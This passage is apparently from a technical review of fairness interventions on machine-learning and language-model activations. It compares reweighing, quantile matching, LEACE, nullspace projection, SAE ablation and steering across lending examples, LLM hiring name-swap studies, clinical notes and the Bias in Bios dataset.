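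Equal true-positive rates at every threshold mean that good borrowers' chances of repaying have the same distribution in both groups. The average ratio is then the same in both groups, and so are the base rates. The argument fails only if the features identify some people as certain to default, which cannot happen with normal distributions.

Sharma and colleagues' theorem on the affirmative action search therefore assumes equal base rates at the start and leaves groups and outcomes unchanged. In their experiment on biographies, they met the condition by reweighing, an older method that gives each person in the training data the weight

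Pr(Y = y) Pr(A = a) / Pr(Y = y, A = a).

In the forced-penalty example, the base rates are 0.6 in group a and 0.4 in group b. In both groups, scores average 1 for good applicants and 0 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each outcome. The most accurate classifier that knows the group uses a threshold of 0.40 for group a and 0.60 for group b, because an applicant from group a is more likely to be good than one from group b with the same score. Its true-positive rates are 88.5% for group a and 78.7% for group b.

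If the groups are equally large, reweighing gives group a's good applicants a weight of 0.83 and its bad applicants a weight of 1.25, and swaps these weights for group b. Both weighted base rates are then 50%, and the best threshold is 0.5 for everyone. In the real population, this threshold gives both groups a true-positive rate of 84.1% and a false-positive rate of 15.9%. Equalized odds also holds there because each error rate is calculated among people with the same outcome, and the weights do not change the distribution of scores among those people.

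Demographic parity does not carry over to the real data, where the selection rates are still 56.8% and 43.2%. Accuracy also falls slightly, from 84.6% to 84.1%, so the conflict between accuracy and fairness disappears only in the weighted data. Reweighing also changes how a classifier is trained, so it does not apply when we only edit the activations of a trained model.

### Edits that do not know the outcome

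Even with equal base rates, an edit may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. Suppose half of each group repays. In group a, borrowers who repay have an average score of 1 and those who don't have an average of 0. In group b, the averages are 0.5 and 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 for both kinds of borrower in both groups. The best classifier has a true-positive rate of 84.1% in group a and 69.1% in group b, because the score separates the two kinds of borrower less well in group b.

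If only group b may change, Sharma and colleagues' formula gives it new averages of 0.67 for good borrowers and −0.17 for bad borrowers, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The best classifier on this new distribution has a true-positive rate of 84.1% in both groups. But to produce the distribution, an edit would have to move good borrowers up by 0.17 on average and bad borrowers down by the same amount. This requires knowing who will repay, which is what the classifier is meant to predict.

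An edit that sees only the activation and the group cannot improve prediction. The best classifier can undo a reversible edit and make the same decisions as before, while an irreversible edit can only lose information. The lender could still equalise the groups by adding noise to group a's scores until they were as uninformative as group b's. Hardt and colleagues found the same drawback with equalized odds.

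Training a classifier on the ideal data and using it on real applicants would not help in this example either. The best threshold for group b is 0.25 on both distributions, so the gap in true-positive rates would still be 15 points.

Sharma and colleagues give an upper limit of √(8 × KL divergence) on the gap that remains in the original population. If the groups are equally large, the divergence here is 0.042 and the limit is 58 points, which is too loose to be useful. If group b makes up 1% of the population, the divergence falls to 0.00085 and the limit to 8.2 points, although the true gap is still 15. The limit is therefore wrong for small groups, because the KL divergence weights each group by its size and a true-positive rate does not depend on group size.

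### Tests on language models

Sharma and colleagues tested their method on the task of predicting people's professions from short biographies, using activations from Meta's Llama-2 7B language model. They estimated the average and spread of each coordinate of the activations, calculated the targets, and applied a transformation of the form av + b, with separate values for every combination of profession and gender.

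They report that the gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell in every profession. In many professions, their method did as well as or better than LEACE and the mean and covariance matching from *Representation Surgery*, by Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues. All the methods had an accuracy between 77% and 79%. The gaps appear only in a chart, without numerical values.

Choosing the right transformation for a new biography again depends on an unknown outcome, because the user would have to know the person's profession, which the classifier is supposed to predict. Sharma and colleagues leave the implementation details to their code. The experiment is evidence that moving activations towards such a target can reduce gaps, but it does not establish that an edit chosen without knowing the outcome would do as well.

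A second experiment treated film genres as groups. Sharma and colleagues steered Llama-3 8B to write more joyful reviews, and GPT-4.1 rated the joy from 0 to 10. Steering worked less well for horror films than for comedies. Mixing a small amount of a corrected vector into the steering vector for horror reviews made them more joyful, but replacing the vector completely made the steering less effective. The experiment shows that an edit can be tuned to work more evenly across groups, although it did not involve decisions about people, such as lending or hiring.

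### Using the group label

Most of these corrections require knowing each person's group when the model makes its decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call this treatment disparity in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* and argue that avoiding it can make matters worse.

An edit can do without the label if the activations reveal the group. Suppose the component along a direction u is typically 5 in the group with higher scores and 1 in the other. The edit

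v′ = v + 0.25(3 − ⟨v,u⟩)w/‖w‖²

lowers scores by 0.5 in the first group and raises them by 0.5 in the second, as quantile matching did above. But a member of the second group whose component is 4 loses 0.25 points instead of gaining 0.5, because their application resembles those of the other group.

Lipton and colleagues found this pattern in methods that use group labels during training but not afterwards. In their simulation, an employer had hired people based only on experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. A classifier trained to equalise hiring rates did so by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

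Lipton and colleagues found the same thing in real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constrained classifier turned down 43 people whom an unconstrained one would have admitted, including five women whose other features resembled men's. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy fell by less than one more percentage point.

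Separate thresholds for each group are also provably the most accurate way to reach any given pair of selection rates. Within each group, the people with the best predicted chances are always selected first, so no one is passed over because of their hair.

American employment law makes this solution difficult. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment, which includes decisions based explicitly on race or sex, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also banned adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-specific thresholds and quantile matching closely fit that description. The ban applies to employment tests, so it does not settle whether these methods are legal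 in lending or medicine.

Inferring the group from the activations may not avoid the legal problem. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the other features fully reveal the group, a rule that reconstructs it should be as suspect as one that uses the label. Ablation and affine editing differ because they are meant to stop the group signal from affecting the decision.

### When the population changes

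A correction fitted to one population may fail in another. In the quantile-matching example, suppose the second group's average score rises from 0 to 0.3 in the next pool of applicants. The old edit still adds 0.5 to that group's scores, so the threshold selects 42.1% of the second group and 30.9% of the first, a gap of 11.2 points in the second group's favour. Without any edit, the gap would be 25.8 points in the first group's favour, so the outdated correction still brings the groups closer to parity than no correction. Refitting it would select 36.3% of both groups.

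Some shifts in the data leave a classifier's gap on one fairness criterion unchanged but widen its gap on another. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) gives conditions under which each gap stays the same. The demographic parity gap does not change if the distribution of features within each group stays the same. The equalized odds gap does not change if that distribution stays the same within each combination of group and outcome.

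The factory closure in Southtown meets only the condition for demographic parity. Applicants' incomes look the same as before, but only 60% of group b's steady earners can now repay. With the lottery fitted earlier, approval rates stay at 37.9% and 31.1%. But group b's true-positive rate falls from 60.6% to 54.0% and its false-positive rate rises from 15.2% to 21.2%, so equalized odds no longer holds. The lender would not notice until it had new repayment data.

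Studies using American census data have found such failures in practice. *Retiring Adult* (2021) tested several fairness methods on models trained in one state and used in another. The results were unpredictable across states but much more stable across years. In *Context matters for fairness* (2022), methods applied state by state did not solve the problem and widened some differences in false-positive rates between racial groups. Neither study edited activations, but an edit fitted to group statistics depends on the population in the same way. A lender can reduce the risk by refitting the edit regularly and not assuming that one region's correction will work in another.

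### A fixed number of places

Many employers and universities have a set number of places, so they cannot fix a threshold in advance. In the quantile-matching example with 100 applicants per group, the original model selects about 66 people and the edited one about 62. To fill 66 places using the edited model, an employer would have to lower the threshold from 1 to 0.94. It would then take 33 people from each group, instead of 50 from the first and 16 from the second, and about 17 people from the first group would lose their places.

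The threshold also depends on who else applies. If 20 outstanding candidates joined the pool, only 46 places would be left for the original 200 applicants, and the threshold would rise to about 1.24. Someone with an edited score of 1.1 would then lose their place, even though their application and the edit were the same. This is true of any ranking, edited or not. Lipton and colleagues showed that separate thresholds remain the most accurate way to achieve parity when the number of places is fixed, but the employer has to set them for each pool.

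The groups' selection rates can also differ by chance. Even if the edit fits the population perfectly and the threshold stays at 1, the difference between the rates has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points with 100 applicants from each group. To get equal rates in every round, an employer has to rank the applicants within each group and select the same share of each, which no edit to a single application can do.

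## Experiments that change only the group signal

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two well-known American studies. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that White-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Researchers now run the same test on language models, and some have used it to evaluate concept interventions.

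### What a name swap measures

Let D(x,g) be 1 if the model accepts CV x under a name that signals group g, and 0 if it rejects it. With n CVs, the test estimates

counterfactual gap = (1/n) Σᵢ [D(xᵢ,a) − D(xᵢ,b)].

Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job adverts. The model accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Only these pairs affect the gap in acceptance rates, which was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

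This average can be small even when many decisions change. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Some of those differences may be due to particular names rather than race.

The counterfactual gap is also the difference in acceptance rates between the two sets of applications, so it looks like a demographic parity gap. The two are equal only because the test pool contains every CV once for each group. In a real pool, let p(x,g) be the probability that the model accepts CV x from a member of group g. The selection gap is then the sum of two terms:

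- signal term: Σₓ Pr(x | A = a) [p(x,a) − p(x,b)]
- CV term: Σₓ p(x,b) [Pr(x | A = a) − Pr(x | A = b)]

A name swap makes the CV term zero by design. In the example with 200 applicants, the signal term was 20 points and the CV term was 30. The signal term may also differ between the test and a real pool. If a model favours a group only when a CV is borderline, the effect will be larger in a pool with more borderline CVs.

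The test usually cannot measure equalized odds or calibration at all, because nobody knows which of the candidates would have been good workers.

### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real CVs from information technology and dropped nine very long ones when testing models they could edit. They gave each CV names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked the model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity.

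With plain prompts, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, racial gaps reached almost 12 points on average across the four instructions. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short explanation before the decision removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

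The substantial gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker, giving plausible reasons both times. None of the explanations that Karvonen and Marks searched mentioned race or gender.

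They then applied their affine edit, fitted on synthetic scenarios, to the four open models. The table shows the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a gap in favour of Black candidates.

| Model | Plain prompt | Meta details | Meta details, edited | College test | College test, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
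| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

In the college test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line placing the candidate in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The edit reduced these gaps too, although it had not been fitted on colleges. This is some evidence that the edit also works on proxies, at least obvious ones. But Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige as well as race, and the test changed only one line of each CV.

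They report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. In the edited Mistral model, the racial gap with Meta's details ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White candidates to 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates, depending on the instruction. The largest remaining gap for a single instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B. Some of this variation is probably noise, because with 111 CVs, each in a male and a female version, one changed decision moves the racial gap by almost half a point.

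The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

### How the edit closed the gaps

A gap can close because one group's acceptance rate rises, the other's falls, or both change. With Meta's details, the edit affected the two models with the largest gaps differently.

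| | White candidates, before | Black candidates, before | White candidates, after | Black candidates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |

In Mistral, nearly all of the change came from accepting fewer Black candidates. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted candidates of both races at a higher rate than it had accepted either group before. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but removing a racial preference doesn't explain why both rates rose. The midpoint between the groups in the synthetic scenarios may not have been a neutral value for these CVs. With plain prompts, average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

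Because the unedited models favoured Black candidates, removing that preference could widen the selection gap in a real pool. In a hypothetical pool, 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants have strong CVs. A model accepts 70% of strong CVs and 20% of weak ones from White applicants, and 80% and 30% from Black applicants, so it selects 50% of each group. If an edit removes the preference by lowering the acceptance rates for Black applicants to those for White applicants, as happened in Mistral, the model selects 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The counterfactual gap falls from 10 points to zero, and the selection gap rises from zero to 10 points.

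Error rates could also become less equal. If 80% of applicants with strong CVs and 20% of those with weak ones would be good workers, the true-positive rate for White applicants is 62.9% with or without the edit, but the edit lowers the rate for Black applicants from 66.4% to 56.4%. If more of the Black applicants had strong CVs, removing the preference could narrow both gaps. A name-swap test would give the same result in either pool.

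### An edit that depended on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applications to universities and employers. Each university application consisted of a name, a grade average, and the numbers of student clubs and strong recommendation letters. The names signalled whether the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

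Instead of subtracting averages, they used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a subspace, a set of directions, that controls how race affects the decision. Let h be the activation for one applicant, s the activation for another, and P the projection onto the subspace. The method replaces h with

h′ = (I − P)h + Ps

and adjusts the subspace until the model makes the decision it would have made if the first applicant had had the second applicant's name. The best subspaces for Gemma reproduced that decision 84 to 85% of the time, compared with about 72% for LLaMA.

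To remove bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with an average over a batch of applicants. If the average is recomputed for every batch, an applicant's result can depend on who else is in the batch.

Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes/no decisions on the same application under names from the four groups, averaged over applications and multiplied by 100. A score of 13.5 means that the name's race affected the decision for roughly 27 to 31% of applications. Opposite changes do not cancel in this score, as they can in the counterfactual gap. The other columns give acceptance rates.

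| | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, universities, before | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.5 |
| Gemma, universities, after | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
| Gemma, jobs, before | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 8.6 |
| Gemma, jobs, after | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 5.3 |
| LLaMA, universities, before | 56.0% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 14.2 |
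| LLaMA, universities, after | 50.0% | 52.8% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 9.6 |
| LLaMA, jobs, before | 83.0% | 65.8% | 78.8% | 50.0% | 26.8 |
| LLaMA, jobs, after | 19.8% | 68.8% | 54.5% | 84.5% | 37.8 |

The bias score fell by 38 to 57% in Gemma, but the order of the groups for university admissions reversed completely. A single score is not enough to detect such reversals. In LLaMA's university decisions, the score fell by a third, yet a 5.5-point advantage for Asian over White applicants became a 6-point disadvantage. In LLaMA's job decisions, the edit reversed the bias and made it larger. The subspace may have contained only one of several race signals that pushed in different directions, so removing it would have left the others unopposed.

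Zeroing the component instead of averaging it worked even better for Gemma's university decisions, with a score of 2.6, but it made the model reject every job applicant, which gives a perfect bias score. Some of the anti-bias instructions Nguyen and Tan tried had the same effect.

The edit's effect also depended on the application's format. A subspace fitted on university applications reduced bias in job applications from 7.3 to 2.7. But applying a subspace fitted on ordinary sentences to the same information in a bulleted list reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. A subspace fitted on lists worked much better when applied to sentences.

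### Why the two results differ

Measurement explains part of the difference. Karvonen and Marks average over CVs and instructions, which lets opposite effects cancel, while Nguyen and Tan's score does not let them cancel. Measurement cannot explain all of it, because the simple gap between Black and White applicants also remained larger in Nguyen and Tan's experiment. For Gemma's university decisions, that gap went from 12.3 points in favour of White applicants to 5.3 points in favour of Black applicants.

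The edits were also very different. Nguyen and Tan changed one layer, and only at the last token of the prompt, so information about the applicant's name could still reach later layers from earlier tokens. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer. Nguyen and Tan's subspace for Gemma had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. A subspace that large probably contained information about the applicant's qualifications and the prompt's format as well as race, which would explain why it worked badly on lists. Karvonen and Marks removed only two directions at each layer, one for race and one for gender, and fitted them on scenarios about many kinds of decision instead of one prompt template.

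The models in their study were also about 4 to 13 times as large, and larger models may represent race more consistently. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Karvonen and Marks's method looks like the better starting point, but their results don't guarantee it will work on a new prompt or model.

### Race features in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tried sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of directions, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To find features related to race, they trained a classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or White from the SAE features of the patient's hospital discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

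In both models, the most predictive feature responded to the term "African-American". It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Strengthening this feature made the models judge more often that a patient might become belligerent, by 51 points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Features for White patients, which came from later layers, changed this rate by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

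Ablating the feature worked fairly well on a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction against stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

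They then used real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. Each note had two versions, one describing the patient as Black and the other as White. They measured bias as the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" answer. For fibroids the difference was 0.51, so if a White patient had a 50% chance of a "yes", a Black patient would have about a 62% chance.

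Ablating seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one reduced the difference for fibroids by only 0.05. It reduced a difference of 0.18 by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy and changed nothing for cocaine abuse. Ablating features in five layers was no more effective. A simple instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better on most tasks, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

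Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. For example, ablating the feature that responds to both "African-American" and cocaine could remove information that matters for the diagnosis. However, realistic text alone cannot explain the failure, since Karvonen and Marks's edit worked on long, real CVs. SAE ablation removes only the part of the race signal that the chosen features capture. The SAEs were also trained on the base models, while the experiments used instruction-tuned versions, so the features may not have fitted well.

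One of Ahsan and Wallace's tests comes close to measuring an error rate. It used 100 pairs of cases from Q-Pain, a set of invented medical cases in which every patient should receive pain medication, so a difference between groups in the share of "yes" answers would be a difference in true-positive rates. They report log-odds instead, which favoured Black patients in the smaller model and White patients in the larger one, and ablation changed neither result.

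They wanted to stop race from affecting answers when it is irrelevant, and changing only the patient's stated race is the right test for that. They did not aim for demographic parity, which they consider risky in medicine because it can mean ignoring clinical facts associated with race.

### Models that show no gap

More recent tests suggest that the direction of bias has changed. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models and found a preference for White names only in GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. Most later models also favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models given Japanese CVs and prompts, and instructions to be fair did not remove it. These studies support the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found,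 but neither tested a concept intervention.

GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender in Gao and colleagues' test. But the test's prompts gave only basic details of each job, and Karvonen and Marks found that gaps can appear once a prompt describes the company, so newer models may still need an edit.

The same model can show a racial gap in one test and not in another. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black and White names and found no racial gap in approvals. The same model had favoured Black job candidates by 10 points when the prompt included Meta's company details.

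Tripathy and Buckmann also found that the average difference between the activations for Black and White names grew through most of the model's layers. When they added 5 to 40 times this difference to the activations in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. They conclude that the model suppresses the influence of race without removing the information, but the use of such large multiples weakens the evidence from the reversals. They also made the model biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its parameters, which suggests that a finding of no bias may not hold after later changes to the model.

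### Effects that pass through other features

With a more realistic pool of applications, researchers could also measure the CV term. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 CVs for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary between groups roughly as they do among real workers. They split the effect of race or gender that passes through the CV into a part that runs through qualifications, which American law may allow an employer to consider, and a part that runs through proxies such as names and addresses.

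Swapping names changes only part of the second path. Yu and colleagues evaluated unedited models, but researchers could use the same CVs to test how an edit changes each part. They could not test whether the edit equalizes error rates, because the dataset does not record who would do the job well.

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) worked with data that do include outcomes. They used TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, to predict reoffending in the COMPAS data and urinary tract infections in young children. They created counterfactuals either by changing only the person's recorded race or by asking a language model to change any other features that race might have affected. They then computed a steering vector from the differences in activations and added it at one layer.

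They measured the effect of race as the average size of the change in predicted probability, so opposite changes could not cancel. They tried each of four steering vectors on both datasets, and the effect of race fell in seven of the eight combinations. Vectors fitted on simple race changes mostly gave larger reductions, of 9 to 15 points, but accuracy sometimes fell by 4 to 6 points. In the eighth combination, the vector fitted on simple race changes in COMPAS was applied to COMPAS itself, and it increased the effect of race by 16.5 points at the chosen strength. Steering can increase the effect because it leaves the race signal in place and can make later layers respond to it more strongly.

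Anderson and colleagues tried to separate the direct effect of race from effects that pass through correlated features by swapping the activations of a single layer. This method distinguishes effects that pass through that layer from effects that bypass it, so it does not quite support their interpretation that the direct effect of race fell while effects through correlated features changed little. When they changed only the recorded race, all other features stayed the same, so none of the effect could have passed through them.

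Before steering, the larger of the two gaps, in true-positive rate and false-positive rate, was 17 points for the infection data and 32 points for COMPAS. Anderson and colleagues do not report these gaps after steering, so their results do not show whether reducing the effect of race brought the model closer to equalized odds.

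## Experiments on labelled biographies and face images

If a dataset records each person's group and true outcome, researchers can calculate each group's true-positive rate with and without an edit. A name-swap test doesn't record who would have been a good worker, so researchers can't use it to compare error rates. It also changes only the name, whereas the people in a labelled dataset differ in all the other ways that real groups differ.

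### Biographies and the true-positive-rate gap

The standard dataset comes from *Bias in Bios* (2019), by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, who collected almost 400,000 short biographies from the web. Each has a label for the person's gender and for one of 28 professions, and a classifier has to predict the profession from the text. For each profession y, the true-positive-rate gap is

gap_y = Pr(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = woman) − Pr(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = man).

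If every gap is zero, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity in each profession. Most studies summarise the 28 gaps by their root mean square,

√( (1/28) Σ_y gap_y² ).

Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling and gives large gaps extra weight. A classifier with a 50-point gap in one profession and none in the others scores 9.4 points, as does one with a 9.4-point gap in every profession. The summary leaves out false positives, so a classifier could score zero and still fail equalized odds.

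De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the fewer women there are in a profession, the worse a classifier is at recognising them compared with the men. Suppose 20% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 50% of the female surgeons and 70% of the male ones. If a recruiter used this classifier to search for surgeons, only about 15% of the surgeons it found would be women.

### Nullspace projection and LEACE

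*Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats both steps on what remains until linear classifiers can no longer predict gender. The paper used 300 classifiers for BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions.

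An edit can hide gender across the whole dataset but leave it detectable within a profession such as nursing. The researchers therefore trained each gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. After the projection, they retrained the layer that predicts professions. The gaps below are root mean squares in percentage points.

| Representation of the text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
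|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Averaged word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |

For BERT, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47. *Null It Out* notes that this kind of blindness to gender does not generally amount to equalized odds or equal opportunity, although it tends to improve them.

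LEACE makes the average activation equal across groups, which requires removing only one direction for a two-group concept. In the BERT experiment in *LEACE*, the gap fell from 19.8 points to 8.4, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 15.8 points, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

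Ordinary training does nothing to discourage a gap, so the refitted classifier can use any remaining feature that helps accuracy, including ones that differ between men and women in the same profession. Nullspace projection kept its gains after retraining, probably because it removed far more directions and searched for them within professions. A concept intervention on a finished model doesn't change the later layers, so the 8.4-point figure is more relevant. Anyone who fine-tunes the model after the edit would have to measure the gap again.

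### Matching means and covariances

LEACE equalises the groups' averages but not their spreads. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh and colleagues match both. For a single coordinate, they leave women's activations alone and replace a man's activation v with

v′ = μ_w + (σ_w/σ_m)(v − μ_m),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for women (w) and men (m). With many coordinates, a matrix takes the place of the ratio σ_w/σ_m, so that the correlations between coordinates match too. If the activations were normally distributed, this would give both groups identical distributions, as quantile matching does for scores. The edit has to know who is a man, so Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender from the activation, which it did with 96.8% accuracy.

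They then trained a new profession classifier after each edit.

| Edit | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama-2 7B gap | Llama-2 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 79.9% | 16.8 | 67.6% | 14.3 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 79.7% | 9.3 | 67.0% | 13.3 | 79.5% |
| Means only | 14.1 | 79.7% | 9.4 | 67.0% | 13.9 | 79.7% |
| Means and covariances | 9.3 | 78.5% | 7.0 | 66.0% | 8.5 | 78.3% |

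Matching covariances as well as means reduced the gap by 40 to 58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The two edits that equalise only the means made little difference for BERT and Llama-2, which is consistent with the refitting result for LEACE.

The order reverses if the profession classifier stays fixed. Simai and colleagues trained a classifier on unedited activations and then moved women's activations towards men's without retraining it. For BERT, matching means gave a gap of 10.9 points and 78.2% accuracy, while matching means and covariances gave a gap of 15.4 points and 74.0% accuracy. They found the same order for a DeepSeek model and a LLaMA model. Rescaling the activations probably disrupts features that the classifier's weights were fitted to, and the classifier can't adapt unless it is retrained. Simai and colleagues' own nonlinear edit did slightly better than matching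 means, with a gap of 10.5 points for BERT. They do not give the gap without an edit, so their figures rank the methods but don't show how much each one reduces the gap.

A concept intervention inside a running model is closer to the fixed-classifier case, so the more thorough match is not necessarily better.

### Why the gap narrows without closing

These edits equalise statistics over all women and all men, but a true-positive rate gap is a difference between women and men in the same profession. If women and men have different mixes of professions, equalising the overall averages can create a difference within professions, as global erasure did when base rates differed.

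Suppose a classifier distinguishes surgeons from nurses and labels anyone who scores above 0 a surgeon. Surgeons make up 40% of the women and 60% of the men. Profession raises the score by 1 for surgeons and lowers it by 1 for nurses. Gender raises it by 0.5 for men and lowers it by 0.5 for women. Within each combination of profession and gender, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

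| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, surgeons | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average score, nurses | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Average score, everyone | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgeons recognised | 69.1% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 78.8% |
| Nurses recognised | 93.3% | 69.1% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The two groups' overall averages start 1.4 apart. Gender bias accounts for 1.0 of this difference, and the different mix of professions accounts for 0.4. Equalising the averages removes the full 1.4, so it overcorrects by 0.4. The gap between how often the classifier recognises male and female surgeons shrinks from 24.2 points to 9.7 and changes direction, so it now recognises female surgeons more often. The root mean square would not show this reversal. Matching the spreads as well would change nothing, because both groups already have the same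 spread.

Real edits can also remove too little. After LEACE, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.87 to 0.39, so the remaining gaps still tended to favour the gender that was more common in the profession. The differences between women's and men's biographies may vary by profession, for example between surgeons and poets. Removing one direction cannot eliminate these differences in all 28 professions unless they all point the same way. Sharma and colleagues address this problem by setting separate targets for each profession and gender, but applying them requires knowing the profession.

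In experiments with tweets, nullspace projection reduced accuracy more when group and outcome were more closely linked. *Null It Out* varied the share of happy and sad tweets written in African-American English and trained a classifier to predict sentiment. When each dialect made up half of both kinds of tweet, nullspace projection reduced the gap between dialects only from 19 points to 16, and accuracy fell by 1 point. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the gap fell from 45 points to 15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Dialect helped predict sentiment in this second case, so hiding it removed much of the information the classifier could use.

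### Features that people choose to remove

The methods above use gender labels to find gender in the activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) propose SHIFT, which relies on human judgement instead. They tested it in a deliberately difficult case, training a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in this data, so no label shows which of the two the classifier should learn.

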